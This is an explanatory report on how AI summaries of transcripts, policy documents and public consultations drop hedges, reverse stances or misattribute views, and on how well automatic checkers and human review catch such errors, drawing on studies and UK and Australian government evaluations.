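### Hedges lost from compressed transcripts

People express doubt differently in speech and in writing, and a summariser may drop spoken doubt as padding. Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, studied 74 long Japanese health videos, which they had labelled as misleading (64) or sound (10). One model summarised the transcripts and another judged whether each video was misleading. The second model classified one misleading video as sound when it was given full transcripts, and 32 when it was given summaries.

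The summaries contained fewer conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "maybe", "kind of" and "I wonder", and more formal ones, such as "possibility" and "it is considered that". They also contained fewer words expressing certainty, so they were not simply more assertive. They read more like written explanations, with a higher proportion of institutional and technical terms. Wake and colleagues suggest that this made misleading videos look authoritative.

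The study doesn't show that the lost hedges caused the errors. Another method, which extracted health-related sentences in their original wording, did not significantly change the hedges, but the judge still passed nine misleading videos as sound. The method had missed most of the relevant sentences. The judge also leaned towards calling videos misleading when it had the full transcript. It mislabeled six of the ten sound videos that way, but only two when it had the summaries. Still, its overall accuracy fell from 90.5% with the transcripts to 54.1% with the summaries. A similar risk is plausible for meetings, because "I kind of wonder whether the audit covered this" may be the only sign that a polite colleague has a serious objection.

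### When a summary may drop a hedge

A summary has to simplify, so it cannot keep every qualification. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that general statements are sometimes justified by the evidence and can help the public understand research. Qualifications can also be unnecessary or make a text harder to read. Liao and colleagues had annotators check 60 of the caveats that models had added without support in the paragraph, and both annotators considered 36 of them redundant. In a test with four readers, the more heavily qualified paragraphs were harder to read.

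But brevity doesn't explain most of the errors in this section. Changing "may be" to "is" saves only one word. Belem and colleagues found that differences in length did not fully account for the changes in certainty, which occurred even when the models only paraphrased single sentences. Keeping Chen's condition, "unless the auditors sign off first", would add only six words, and it is the most useful part of the sentence.

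A better test is whether the hedge could change what the overseer does. If Ortiz says "I think we should maybe meet again on Tuesday" and everyone agrees, the summary can report a meeting on Tuesday, because the "maybe" was politeness. If Evans says the failure rate "might be around 2 per cent" and company policy forbids a release above 3 per cent, the summary should keep the hedge, because longer tests could show a rate above the limit. If the limit were 50 per cent, the summary could reasonably shorten the caveat.

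The summariser often has no information about the limit or the decision the reader has to make. By default, it should therefore keep conditions, withdrawals and doubts about a key figure. The same default should cover the distinctions between a finding and a recommendation, between discussing an option and deciding on it (which MeetingProbe's assistants often lost), and between "might" and "must" in a privacy policy. A change of tense is usually less serious, but "the system passed its tests" and "the system passes its tests" differ if someone has changed the system since.

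## Counting the errors and detecting them automatically

Researchers have reported error rates from under 1% to over 90% for AI summaries and reports. Models differ in quality, but much of that range comes from what the researchers counted. False negations appeared in 0.4% of the sentences in GPT-4's clinical notes, while DIAL-SUMMER found viewpoint distortion in 20.8% of summaries. MeetingProbe reports an error rate of 5.2% of questions for GPT-5.2-chat, and it classes 10.7% of failures as speaker misattribution. These figures have to be converted to a common unit before anyone can rank them.

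### From claims to summaries

*TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) reports error rates by sentence and by summary. Linguists checked every sentence for errors in summaries of interviews and city council meetings. When GPT-3.5 summarised the main topics of the council meetings, 4.4% of its sentences and 10.9% of its summaries contained an error.

The second figure is higher because a summary has several chances to go wrong. If each claim has a probability p of being wrong, and the n claims in a summary go wrong independently of one another, then

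share of summaries with an error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a summary makes 40 claims and each has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the chance that the summary contains at least one error is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise that 99.5% of the claims in its summaries are correct, even though nearly one summary in five contains an error.

The same number of errors affects fewer summaries when the errors cluster. At an error rate of 0.5%, a thousand summaries of 40 claims each would contain about 200 wrong claims, but if these came in groups of four, only 50 summaries would be affected. Treating errors as independent was a reasonable approximation in TofuEval. The summaries averaged 2.7 sentences, so independent errors in 4.4% of sentences would affect 11.4% of summaries, close to the actual 10.9%.

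The rate per claim also depends on what counts as one claim. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o split articles into 22.4 claims on average, and Gemma-27b split them into 14.0. One wrong claim in an average article would be an error rate of 4.5% by GPT-4o's count and 7.1% by Gemma's.

The choice of material can matter even more. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, found errors in 43% of the summaries from one news collection and 92% of those from another. The second collection required more rewriting, but the researchers also tested different systems on it. Some collections are deliberately difficult, for example FaithBench, which uses articles whose summaries earlier checkers had disagreed about. Its error rates, like MeetingProbe's, are useful for comparing models but too high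 to estimate how often an overseer will be misled.

### How the checkers work

Counting errors by hand is slow, so researchers have built several kinds of automatic checker. An entailment model reads a passage and a statement, and estimates whether the passage supports the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. Many of these models can't take in a long document at once. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, used a procedure that gets round this:

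1. For each sentence of the summary, find the source sentences that resemble it most.
2. Add the neighbouring sentences to each of these, to give some context.
3. Score how well each resulting passage supports the summary sentence, and keep the highest score.
4. Average the scores of all the sentences in the summary.

Keeping the highest score makes sense when one supporting passage is enough, but not for a position that someone later withdraws. In the invented meeting, "Bell supported the date" would score highly against line 2, and the withdrawal in line 7 could not lower the score unless it fell in the same passage. Averaging can also hide one reversed position among ten accurate sentences.

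Question-answering checkers turn a statement in the summary into a question, answer it from both the summary and the source, and compare the answers. This should work well for misattribution. If Chen won't approve the release without an audit but the summary attributes this position to Dahl, the question "Who won't approve the release without an audit?" will get "Dahl" from the summary and "Chen" from the transcript. A lost "not" is harder to catch this way. The question "What did Dahl call unreasonable?" gets "a limited trial" from the faulty summary, and a model that overlooks the "not" in the transcript might give the same answer, since the same words appear there.

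Other checkers split the summary into short claims and verify each one. This shows the overseer which claim failed, but the splitting can introduce errors. For example, it might turn "Dahl said that Haddad thinks the logging is inadequate" into "The logging is inadequate", which the transcript does not support even though it supports the original sentence.

Splitting a summary into separate claims does not always improve accuracy either. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested checkers on four collections of summaries. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 73.0% when it checked separate claims and 76.6% or 77.4%, depending on the prompt, when it judged whole summaries. The instructions also differed, so splitting may not explain the whole gap. A small dedicated checker, MiniCheck-RoBERTa, improved from 62.5% to 68.8% with splitting.

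An LLM judge can also work through a checklist of narrow questions. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (Sheth, Jonke and colleagues, 2026) tests a version in which a model writes the questions from a description of the task and scores each text from 1 to 10 on every question. A small neural network, trained on English examples with human labels, then converts the scores into a verdict. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, balanced accuracy on news summaries in eight other languages rose from 70.1% with a plain prompt to 74.9%. Two existing checklist methods reached 71.5% and 72.0%, so some of the gain probably came from the human labels.

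### Tests with negations and swapped names

A good overall score doesn't show that a checker can find reversed positions, because some test collections contain few of them. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) describes FactCC, a checker trained on sentences that a program had altered by adding or removing "not" or by swapping names, pronouns or numbers. The researchers noted that negation errors were less common in real summaries than the other kinds. FRANK, a collection by Pagnoni and colleagues, contains real mistakes that people sorted by type. It covers wrong names but has no category for negation, and it classes "rejected" in place of "approved" as a wrong relation.

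*LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) introduced SummEdits, which went back to artificial errors. GPT-3.5 made small changes to accurate summaries, and annotators decided which changes made them wrong. Of the faulty summaries, 78% had a changed name or phrase, 48% had a word replaced by its opposite, and 18% had an inserted negation; some had more than one of these. GPT-4's balanced accuracy was 92.7% on inserted negations, 82.2% on changed names or phrases, and 81.3% on opposites.

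A stance reversal can just as easily replace a word with its opposite, such as "supports" with "opposes", so the good result for negation may not apply to every reversal. A summary can also drop a "not", as happened with Dahl's sentence, which leaves no unusual word for the checker to detect. The same paper tested language models on FactCC's altered sentences, where swapped pronouns were the hardest error to find. The models' average accuracy on them was only 39%, which suggests they would struggle to catch misattributions that depend on "he" or "she".

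Unlike these collections, TofuEval uses mistakes that language models themselves made when summarizing conversations. Its error types include contradictions, opinions stated as fact, and facts attached to the wrong person or thing. Checkers detected invented information fairly well and the other types less reliably. GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of 64% to 75% on summaries of main topics.

Negation can also make a checker mis-score a correct summary. Mujahid and colleagues had GPT-4o reword summaries using logically equivalent negations, much as "the ban remains in force" could become "the ban has not been lifted". A good checker should give both versions the same score. One of the six they tested, UniEval, did not do so for science fiction, legal judgments or research papers. Another, MiniCheck, was stable under most kinds of rewording but had trouble with negation, especially in judgments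 of the European Court of Human Rights. The rewording introduced no errors, so these results point to false alarms rather than missed reversals, and such false alarms are likely to be common when checking summaries of legislation.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In the study by Tamber and colleagues, no plain LLM judge reached an average of 78% over the four collections. On FaithBench, which is deliberately hard, the best judge was OpenAI's o3-mini, with 68.8%. Showing the judge nine other summaries of the same article, with people's notes on the errors in each, raised this to 84.0%. It then caught 322 of 396 faulty summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 sound ones. This is a good way to rank summarising models on a fixed set of articles, but it does little for an official with a new submission, because nobody has annotated nine other summaries of it.

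A checker can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *SummExecEdit* (2024) requires models to explain the errors they find. Claude 3.7 Sonnet detected errors with 73% accuracy, but the best joint score for detection and explanation, from Claude 3 Opus, was only 0.49. An overseer who follows a wrong explanation could check the wrong sentence, find no error and approve the summary.

These models are old now. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) used a much newer one, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to judge 146 SummEdits summaries of chats and meetings, half of which were sound. When asked only for a verdict, it passed 91.1% of the sound summaries and caught 76.0% of the faulty ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 84%. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 80% to 83% on the same kinds of conversation, and people scored 89% to 91%. The new sample is small and differs from the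 2023 one, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that newer models have solved the problem.

### How a checklist sets the standard

Asgari, Ying and colleagues at Microsoft then tried to improve on the plain verdict. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote ten questions and ranked them by importance. Several cover the errors that matter most to overseers: reversing a decision or stance, attributing a statement to the wrong participant, presenting a tentative plan as firm, and dropping negations, conditions or exceptions. A summary passed only if the judge answered yes to every question.

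| Instructions to the judge | Sound summaries passed | Faulty summaries caught |
|---|---|---|
| Give a verdict | 91.1% | 76.0% |
| 3 questions | 86.3% | 77.4% |
| 6 questions | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| 10 questions | 76.7% | 83.6% |

Longer checklists caught more errors but rejected even more sound summaries. Much of this is because a summary passes only if every answer is yes. If ten questions each independently fail 5% of sound summaries, only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) will pass, even though no single question would look faulty on its own.

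The researchers next gave Opus a set of 46 summaries with human verdicts and had it revise the checklist to match. On 100 other summaries, the revised checklist passed 40 of the 51 sound ones (78.4%) and caught 40 of the 49 faulty ones (81.6%). They then told Opus to review the checklist again for gaps and ambiguity, without human verdicts. After one review, the checklist passed only 28 of the sound summaries (54.9%). After two, it passed 30 and caught 42 of the faulty ones.

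The review also added some of the most useful questions on the list. One is whether the summary gives the final version of a decision or stance that changed during the conversation, which would catch the error about Bell. Two others are whether the summary omits a condition on which a decision depended, and whether it treats reported speech as the speaker's own view. At the same time, Opus made existing questions stricter by replacing "a reasonable reading" of the conversation with "clearly implied" and withdrawing the allowance for loose phrasing. The study doesn't report which of these changes caused the rejections, so the question about changed decisions may not have contributed to them.

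It may also be more valuable than the test could show. To measure what each question contributes, Asgari, Ying and colleagues divide the responsibility for a rejected text equally among the questions it failed. If it failed the set of questions F, each question in F receives

1 / |F|,

where |F| is the number of questions in the set. Shares from faulty texts count as credit and shares from sound texts as blame. But a question gets no credit if none of the test summaries contains the error it looks for, and SummEdits consists of small edits to sound summaries, few of which are likely to involve a superseded decision. Anyone who wants to keep such a question needs some labelled examples of that error.

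The choice of judge mattered less than the questions on the checklist. In a separate task with security reports, changing the questions raised the share of correct reports that passed from about 4% to 96%, while three Claude models applying the same questions differed by only a few percentage points. Judges from other developers might have differed more. Still, if an organisation lets a model revise its own checklist, the standard for an acceptable summary could change without anyone deciding to change it.

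### A judge that counted reports as errors

A checker can also measure the wrong thing. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Carson Rodrigues re-examined his own experiment, in which three AI agents planned a holiday together. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. In one condition the agents exchanged no messages, and in another each agent received everything the other two wrote. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared the agents' outputs with six facts about the trip and flagged every statement that contradicted one. The share of facts flagged rose from 28.9% without messages to 55.4% with full sharing, and Rodrigues concluded that sharing had spread the error.

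But suppose the planner wrote that the booking record listed Lisbon while the task specified Barcelona. The judge would flag that sentence because Lisbon is incompatible with the correct destination, even though the sentence is true and warns the reader about the conflict.

To separate the two cases, Rodrigues had three judges from different companies re-score 1,832 saved outputs from several versions of the experiment. For each fact, they recorded whether the output asserted a wrong value, attributed one to another source, gave the right value or didn't mention the fact. These are the results for the original comparison, with the majority label of the three judges:

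| Share of facts | No messages | Full sharing | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value asserted | 12.5% | 10.4% | −2.1 |
| Wrong value attributed to another source | 14.8% | 36.9% | +22.0 |
| Wrong value mentioned at all | 27.3% | 47.3% | +20.0 |

The last row sums the other two and corresponds to what the original judge measured. Nearly all of the apparent effect came from agents accurately reporting a teammate's mistake. The small fall in asserted errors could be due to chance. Under full sharing, the planner and the adviser produced 50 of the scored outputs. In 49 of them, the wrong destination appeared only as someone else's claim, and the remaining output gave the correct destination.

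Rodrigues withdrew the claim that sharing spreads errors, which he had published in June 2026 based on earlier runs. He could not re-score those runs because he had saved only the judge's summaries of the outputs, an example of why an overseer should keep the source.

The correction is itself open to question, because no person has yet checked the new labels and the main comparison includes only ten trials with full sharing. In a later set of 40 trials per condition, sharing reduced asserted errors by 5 points if two Claude judges had to agree, but increased them by 1.6 points if either judge's label was enough. Whichever rule Rodrigues used, sharing produced many more mentions of wrong values in these trials, as in the earlier ones. The evidence against the original measure is therefore stronger than the evidence that sharing never spreads errors.

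Such a judge would give a better score to an agent that ignored the conflict than to one that reported it. Distinguishing assertion from attribution requires a different prompt but no extra model calls, and the whole re-scoring cost $2.71.

### How many alarms are real

Even a checker that measures the right thing can raise mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose that 2% of summaries are wrong, and that a checker catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 summaries, 20 are wrong and the checker catches 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 sound ones. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

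(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 27%.

That can still be worthwhile. An overseer who compared the 67 flagged summaries with their sources would find 18 of the 20 errors, leaving only two among the 933 unflagged summaries. But nearly three in four flags would be false, so a flag alone would not prove an error.

Actual checkers have done worse than this imaginary one. The table applies some of the rates given above to the same 1,000 summaries, 20 of them wrong:

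| Checker | Faulty summaries caught | Sound summaries flagged | Alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary example | 90% | 5% | 67 | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, plain verdict | 76.0% | 8.9% | 102 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, ten questions | 83.6% | 23.3% | 245 | 7% |
| o3-mini with nine annotated summaries | 81.3% | 13.3% | 147 | 11% |

The ten questions would find between one and two more errors than the plain verdict, but would also raise about 140 more false alarms. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because the summaries came from collections harder than everyday material. Some of the "false" alarms may also be real errors that annotators missed. An annotator for *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* reviewed 101 summaries that GPT-4 had rejected but that were labelled as sound in an older collection, and found that GPT-4 had correctly identified an error in 80 of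 them.

Test results often hide this problem because researchers commonly build test sets by planting errors. One checklist in the study by Asgari, Ying and colleagues caught 98.6% of flawed security reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. On a test set in which 90% of the reports are flawed, it would be 89% accurate despite rejecting almost everything. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier for the share of errors caught and the share of sound summaries flagged, as well as the accuracy.

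The overseer also needs an estimate of how common the errors are. If 18% of summaries contain a mistake, as in the example with 40 claims, about 80% of the hypothetical checker's alarms would be correct. Reversed positions are presumably much rarer than mistakes overall, so an overseer looking only for reversals should expect most alarms to be false or to flag other mistakes.

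## Summaries of policy documents and public consultations

An automatic checker compares a claim with the passage that should support it. This works for a summary of one policy text, where each claim should match a clause, but not for a claim such as "19% of responses mentioned nationalisation", which no single response can confirm or refute.

Officials use AI to summarize both policy documents and public consultations, and the errors differ. A model that summarizes a single document may replace a verb with a stronger one or omit an exception. A tool that summarizes thousands of consultation responses usually sorts them by topic, so it can identify the topic correctly without showing which side anyone took.

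### Rights and exceptions in privacy policies

Dewri (2025), in *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents*, describes the mistakes that language models can make when they explain a privacy policy. Three of them change what the policy commits a company to. The examples here are invented:

| Error | Policy | Faulty summary |
|---|---|---|
| Weak verb made strong | We may delete your data on request. | The company will delete your data on request. |
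| Exception dropped | We do not share your data except with our advertisers. | The company does not share your data. |
| Data flow confused | Our payment provider stores your card number. | The company stores your card number. |

The first error is a certainty distortion, but in a legal text it also turns an option into an obligation.

Dewri then asked GPT-4o questions about the 2,800-word privacy policy of IEEE, an engineers' association, including whether a user could opt out of data collection. The model answered yes and suggested unsubscribing from IEEE's messages. The policy lets people correct their data and unsubscribe, but it doesn't mention opting out of collection. An official using this answer to check whether companies offer an opt-out would have recorded a right that the policy doesn't give.

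Another question was whether IEEE would erase someone's data on request under the GDPR, the European data protection law. The answer began with "Yes" and left out the law's exceptions, such as the one for data needed in a legal claim. Those exceptions are in the law rather than the policy, so a faithful summary of the policy alone could also omit them. The model could produce them, however, and did so once Dewri added "Provide a comprehensive answer" to the question.

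When Dewri asked for the purpose of each item of data, the model supplied plausible purposes that the policy doesn't give for emergency contacts and location. Asking for purposes "explicitly stated" in the policy fixed this. But Dewri had read the policy and so could choose the right wording. An overseer who relies on the model instead won't know which exception or purpose to ask about.

Dewri chose these few examples, all from one model and one policy, to illustrate problems, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. They are also answers to questions rather than summaries.

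### Filling in a policy survey

The OECD and the European Commission keep a database of science and innovation policies, which national experts fill in through a survey. Cole, Deschryvere and colleagues (2026), in *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses*, tested whether GPT-4o could answer the survey from the web pages the experts had cited. For each of 845 policy initiatives from six countries, the model chose labels from fixed lists of policy instruments, target groups and themes, and wrote a description and a statement of objectives.

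The paper, published in September 2026, reports 84% to 95% agreement on the labels, but it counts an initiative as a match if the model and the expert had at least one label in common. An initiative would count as a match even if the expert chose universities, small firms and civil society, and the model chose universities, investors and national government.

Chance could account for much of the highest figure, the 95% for target groups. Experts chose four or five groups per initiative from a list of 33, and the model chose five or six. Six groups picked at random would include at least one of an expert's five about 66% of the time. Chance explains less of the results for instruments and themes, where experts typically chose only one or two labels. The model also assigned more labels than the experts did (2,336 instruments, compared with 1,281), which makes a match more likely.

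The model's written answers differed more from the expert's. Its description of the policy overlapped closely with the expert's in 74% of cases, but its statement of objectives did so in only 41% and had no overlap in about 36%. The model often listed the steps for carrying out a policy where the expert gave its broader aim. Cole and colleagues see this largely as a difference of emphasis, and an expert may know aims that the web page doesn't state. Another copy of GPT-4o judged the overlap, which makes these percentages less certain. Still, an overseer who reads a list of procedures under "objectives" may not learn what the policy is for.

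GPT-4o was more than two years old when the study appeared, so newer models may do better. The comparison also did not test for lost exceptions or reversed rules, because a policy that bans a practice and one that permits it could have the same instrument, target group and theme.

### The Australian trial of 2024

Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, ran an early comparison of AI and human summaries in 2024. It had the model Llama2-70B and its own staff summarise five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry, focusing on the submissions' recommendations and mentions of ASIC. Reviewers scored the summaries without being told that a model had written some of them. The staff's summaries received 81% of the available marks and the model's received 47%.

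The reviewers complained that the model often missed emphasis, nuance and context. It left out relevant material, included wrong or irrelevant material, and had particular trouble finding references to ASIC. Some reviewers thought using it would create more work, since someone would have to check the summaries against the submissions.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest. Llama 2, released in 2023, could take in only about 4,000 tokens at once, too few for a long submission, whereas current models can read hundreds of pages. The trial also used only five documents, which is too few to measure any model's error rate, and its marks combined several qualities, so they don't show how often the model misreported a submission's position.

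### How Consult sorts responses, and what F1 measures

ASIC's model had to describe each submission. Consult, the UK government's tool, only sorts responses under themes. Officials edit and approve its list of themes, and Consult then assigns one or more themes to each response. Officials use the counts to see which concerns were most common.

In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested Consult on the Scottish consultation about lip fillers and other cosmetic procedures. They are part of the Incubator for AI, the government team that built the tool. Six officials divided the responses between them. They saw each response with Consult's themes already ticked, and could add or remove ticks. The evaluators treated the official's final choices as correct and scored Consult against them using F1.

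As in Murzaku and Rambow's test on reported speech, F1 combines the share of the tool's answers that are correct (precision) with the share of the correct answers that it found (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a consultation asks whether clinics should need a licence to give lip fillers, and two people reply:

| Response | Official's themes | Tool's themes | Precision | Recall | F1 |
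|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes. A licence would keep amateurs out." | licensing, untrained staff | licensing, untrained staff | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "No. A licence is a tax on honest clinics, and amateurs will ignore it." | licensing, untrained staff, cost | licensing, untrained staff | 1 | 2/3 | 0.8 |

The tool's average F1 is 0.9. It loses marks for missing a theme, and would also lose marks for adding a wrong one.

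On the Scottish responses, Consult's average F1 was 0.76, and officials left its themes unchanged for 60% of responses. The median review took 23 seconds, which is fast but not implausible, because the responses that took 20 to 30 seconds averaged 48 words. Sorting by theme is also partly a matter of opinion. In an earlier test, two reviewers chose identical themes only 62% of the time, and their F1 against each other was 0.81.

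Makinson and colleagues argue that the remaining differences hardly matter, because policymakers care more about the order of the themes than the exact counts. In their example question, Consult and the officials had the same top three themes but disagreed about which came first. Consult counted 318 responses for one theme and 277 for another, while the officials counted 250 and 329. A report based on Consult's counts would therefore have named a different "most common concern" than one based on the officials' counts. In four of the six questions, one theme's rank differed by four or five places between the two.

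### When reviewers see the AI's answer first

The ticks on the screen may have influenced the officials. People tend to stay close to the first answer they are given, which psychologists call anchoring. A reviewer may accept an arguable theme that the tool has ticked, even though they would not have thought to add it themselves. This raises the score without making the tool more accurate.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports results from a blind test and live pilots of a similar tool, which the department built with the Alan Turing Institute. In the blind test, people assigned themes to about 9,100 responses without seeing the tool's work. In the pilots, researchers corrected the tool's themes for 720 responses. The tool's F1 score was 0.75 in the blind test and 0.93 in the pilots.

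Anchoring, which the department names as a risk, is one possible explanation for the gap. Another is that the two tests used different responses. Paid volunteers, rather than consultation respondents, answered eight of the eleven blind questions, and crowd workers assigned the themes. Six of the seven pilot questions came from a consultation on booking driving tests, and the other came from a survey of residents of Kharkiv, Ukraine. The department had also upgraded the tool's models before some of the pilots.

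The remaining three blind questions came from a real call for ideas on transport, and the department's own researchers assigned the themes. They make a fairer comparison:

| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, all 11 questions | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Blind, the 3 real questions (simple average) | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Reviewers saw the tool's themes, 7 questions | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

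On those three questions alone, the gap shrinks from 0.18 to 0.11, so differences between the datasets probably explain a good part of it. Most of the remaining gap is in precision, and it fits the pattern that anchoring would produce. Reviewers who could see the tool's themes accepted nearly all of them, whereas people who worked independently left out many of them.

A more favourable reading is that people working alone get tired and miss themes, which they catch when they see the tool's suggestions. In that case, the 0.93 would be closer to the truth. To find out, the department would have to give two groups of reviewers the same responses and show the tool's answers to only one group.

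The department also measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. On 50 responses to one of the transport questions, two researchers had a kappa of 0.77 with each other, while the tool had a kappa of 0.60 with a researcher. On 50 responses from Kharkiv, where reviewers corrected the tool's work, the researchers scored 0.75 with each other and the tool scored 0.92. In blind comparisons, the tool agreed with crowd workers slightly more than they agreed with one another. The samples of 50 are small, but the tool may be about as consistent as a crowd worker and less consistent than a trained researcher.

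### Later results for Consult

Consult's scores have risen since the Scottish test. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* describes how the Independent Water Commission used Consult in its review of the regulation of water companies in England and Wales. Consult sorted over 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Consult's F1 was 0.79 against one group of experts and 0.82 against another, while the two groups' F1 against each other was 0.74.

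The same announcement reports that Consult agreed with at least one of the two groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison is weaker evidence than the F1 scores, because Consult had two chances to agree and each group had one. A third group of experts that agreed with each of the first two 55% of the time, independently, would agree with at least one of them about 80% of the time (1 − 0.45²).

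The largest evaluation, the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), covers a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits, for which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. Consult's F1 was 0.816, while the F1 between two reviewers of the same response was 0.710. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged 73% of the time. The report concludes that Consult performs at least as well as a human process.

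That conclusion is too strong, because the reviewers all started from Consult's answer. Suppose Consult ticks themes A and B, then one reviewer adds C and another adds D. Consult scores 0.8 against each reviewer, but the reviewers score only 0.67 against each other. Consult looks more reliable than the reviewers because each reviewer made a different change to the same starting point. The two figures also come from different phases of the evaluation, and policy experts gave feedback on the themes in between.

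Consult's scores on responses from an organised campaign differed widely between phases. In the first phase, it scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, slightly below the 0.48 they scored against each other. In the second phase, with one reviewer per response, it scored about 0.86. The Incubator for AI calls this encouraging but doesn't explain why the score nearly doubled. Without an explanation, neither figure is a safe guide to how well Consult handles campaigns.

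### The right theme and the wrong side

In the invented consultation on lip fillers, one person wants licences and the other opposes them. The tool correctly assigned "licensing" to both. An official who looked only at the theme counts might take the two mentions as support for licensing. F1 would stay at 0.9 even if the tool completely misunderstood both responses, because the score depends only on which themes were assigned.

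The Scottish reviewers seem to have needed a way to record opposition. They used the label "Other" 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. The label was meant for themes missing from the list, but reviewers said they also used it for negative responses that didn't fit elsewhere. In other cases they had found a new theme or overlooked an existing one. The evaluation doesn't say how often each reason applied, so the number of negative responses labelled "Other" is unknown. But some of the reviewers' changes lowered Consult's F1 because it hadn't recorded negative responses, which its list of themes had no place for.

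Real reports also contain such labels. The Independent Water Commission (2025) asked people which outcomes they most wanted from the water system. Among the 361 who answered "other" and explained their answer, the most common theme was "Nationalisation", in 19% of responses. Most people who raised it were probably in favour, since the question asked what they wanted, but readers can't tell that from the label alone. "Regulation and accountability", at 9%, is harder to interpret, because someone who mentions regulation may want more or less of it.

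Consult measures stance, but its themes do not show it. DSIT's record of the tool describes a step in which a language model labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. The Incubator for AI's *Welcome to ThemeFinder*, the guide to the software behind Consult, also says this step analyses the "position of each response". Consult uses these labels to group similar responses before it looks for themes. It then rewords any theme that implies agreement or disagreement, so that the final list is neutral.

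An early test compared Consult's position labels with those of a senior policy adviser on 200 responses to each of three questions. They matched about 85% of the time, which DSIT describes as comparable to the two other officials who took part. Some of the mismatches may be responses whose position was unclear, so the share of positions that Consult reversed may be lower than 15%. The test used GPT-4o, and later versions may do better.

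Even so, an error rate of that size could badly distort the count when one side is small. If 950 people supported a proposal and 50 opposed it, a tool that put 15% of each group on the wrong side would report about 185 opponents, of whom only about 43 opposed the proposal. An official would think that opposition was nearly four times as common as it was, and someone who read a sample of the "opponents" would find mostly supporters.

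None of the later evaluations gives a score for position. The Independent Water Commission mentions a test of how well the tool identified "themes and sentiment" but gives no figure for either in its account of the method, and the government's published scores do not separate the two. The evaluation for the benefits consultation measured only themes.

The Department for Transport doesn't score stance either, but its reviewers reported cases in which the tool had misread the sentiment of a response, and others in which it had assigned a theme without enough evidence. The department calls the misread responses edge cases and doesn't count them. Its developers also hoped to use the model's probabilities to flag doubtful themes for review, but the probabilities were very high for every answer they tested, including the wrong ones.

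Both this evaluation and the one on disability benefits checked for bias against groups of respondents. The Department for Transport compared results by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and language, and found no consistent differences. The benefits evaluation found none by disability. Neither tested whether the tool was less accurate for opponents of a proposal than for supporters, which may matter more in a consultation.

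### Do neutral themes need a side?

Neutral themes, which name a subject but not a position on it, have the advantage of grouping everyone who raised the subject without requiring a model to decide what an ambiguous response meant. Many consultations ask people to tick "agree" or "disagree" before they explain their answer, which records their position without AI. The Department for Transport's tool can use these answers to produce separate lists of themes for supporters and opponents. When officials do this, it matters much less that a theme's name doesn't show a position.

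But the tick box doesn't always show a respondent's stance. Some questions, such as the Water Commission's, have no "agree" or "disagree" to tick. Some people tick "agree" and then write "but only if small clinics are exempt", so the box records conditional support as plain support. A person can also support a proposal as a whole but oppose the part that a theme describes. For a theme such as "licensing", it would help to count the responses for, against and unclear separately, and to let officials read the responses behind each number.

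### Minority positions

A summary can also misrepresent a consultation by leaving out the people who disagree with the majority. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models for this problem. The researchers collected opinions from Americans on ten public questions and had models summarise them. In a separate exercise, people wrote their own opinion and rated how well a summary represented it. The researchers collected 4,500 sets of these ratings, using 3,600 to train a small model that predicts the rating for any opinion and summary, and 900 to test it.

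For two of the questions, one on tariffs and one on how AI changes people's lives, the researchers then asked 1,000 new people for their opinions and whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. All 18 models represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs (roughly two-thirds of a point on the human raters' five-point scale) and about 0.02 for AI (roughly one-sixth of a point).

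People can be wrong about whether their view is unusual. One person in the self-described minority said only that they were unsure about tariffs and wanted more data, which many others had said too. So the researchers also used software to find opinions with rare content, such as that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race. These opinions also scored lower, by an average of 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. When the researchers picked groups at random instead, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

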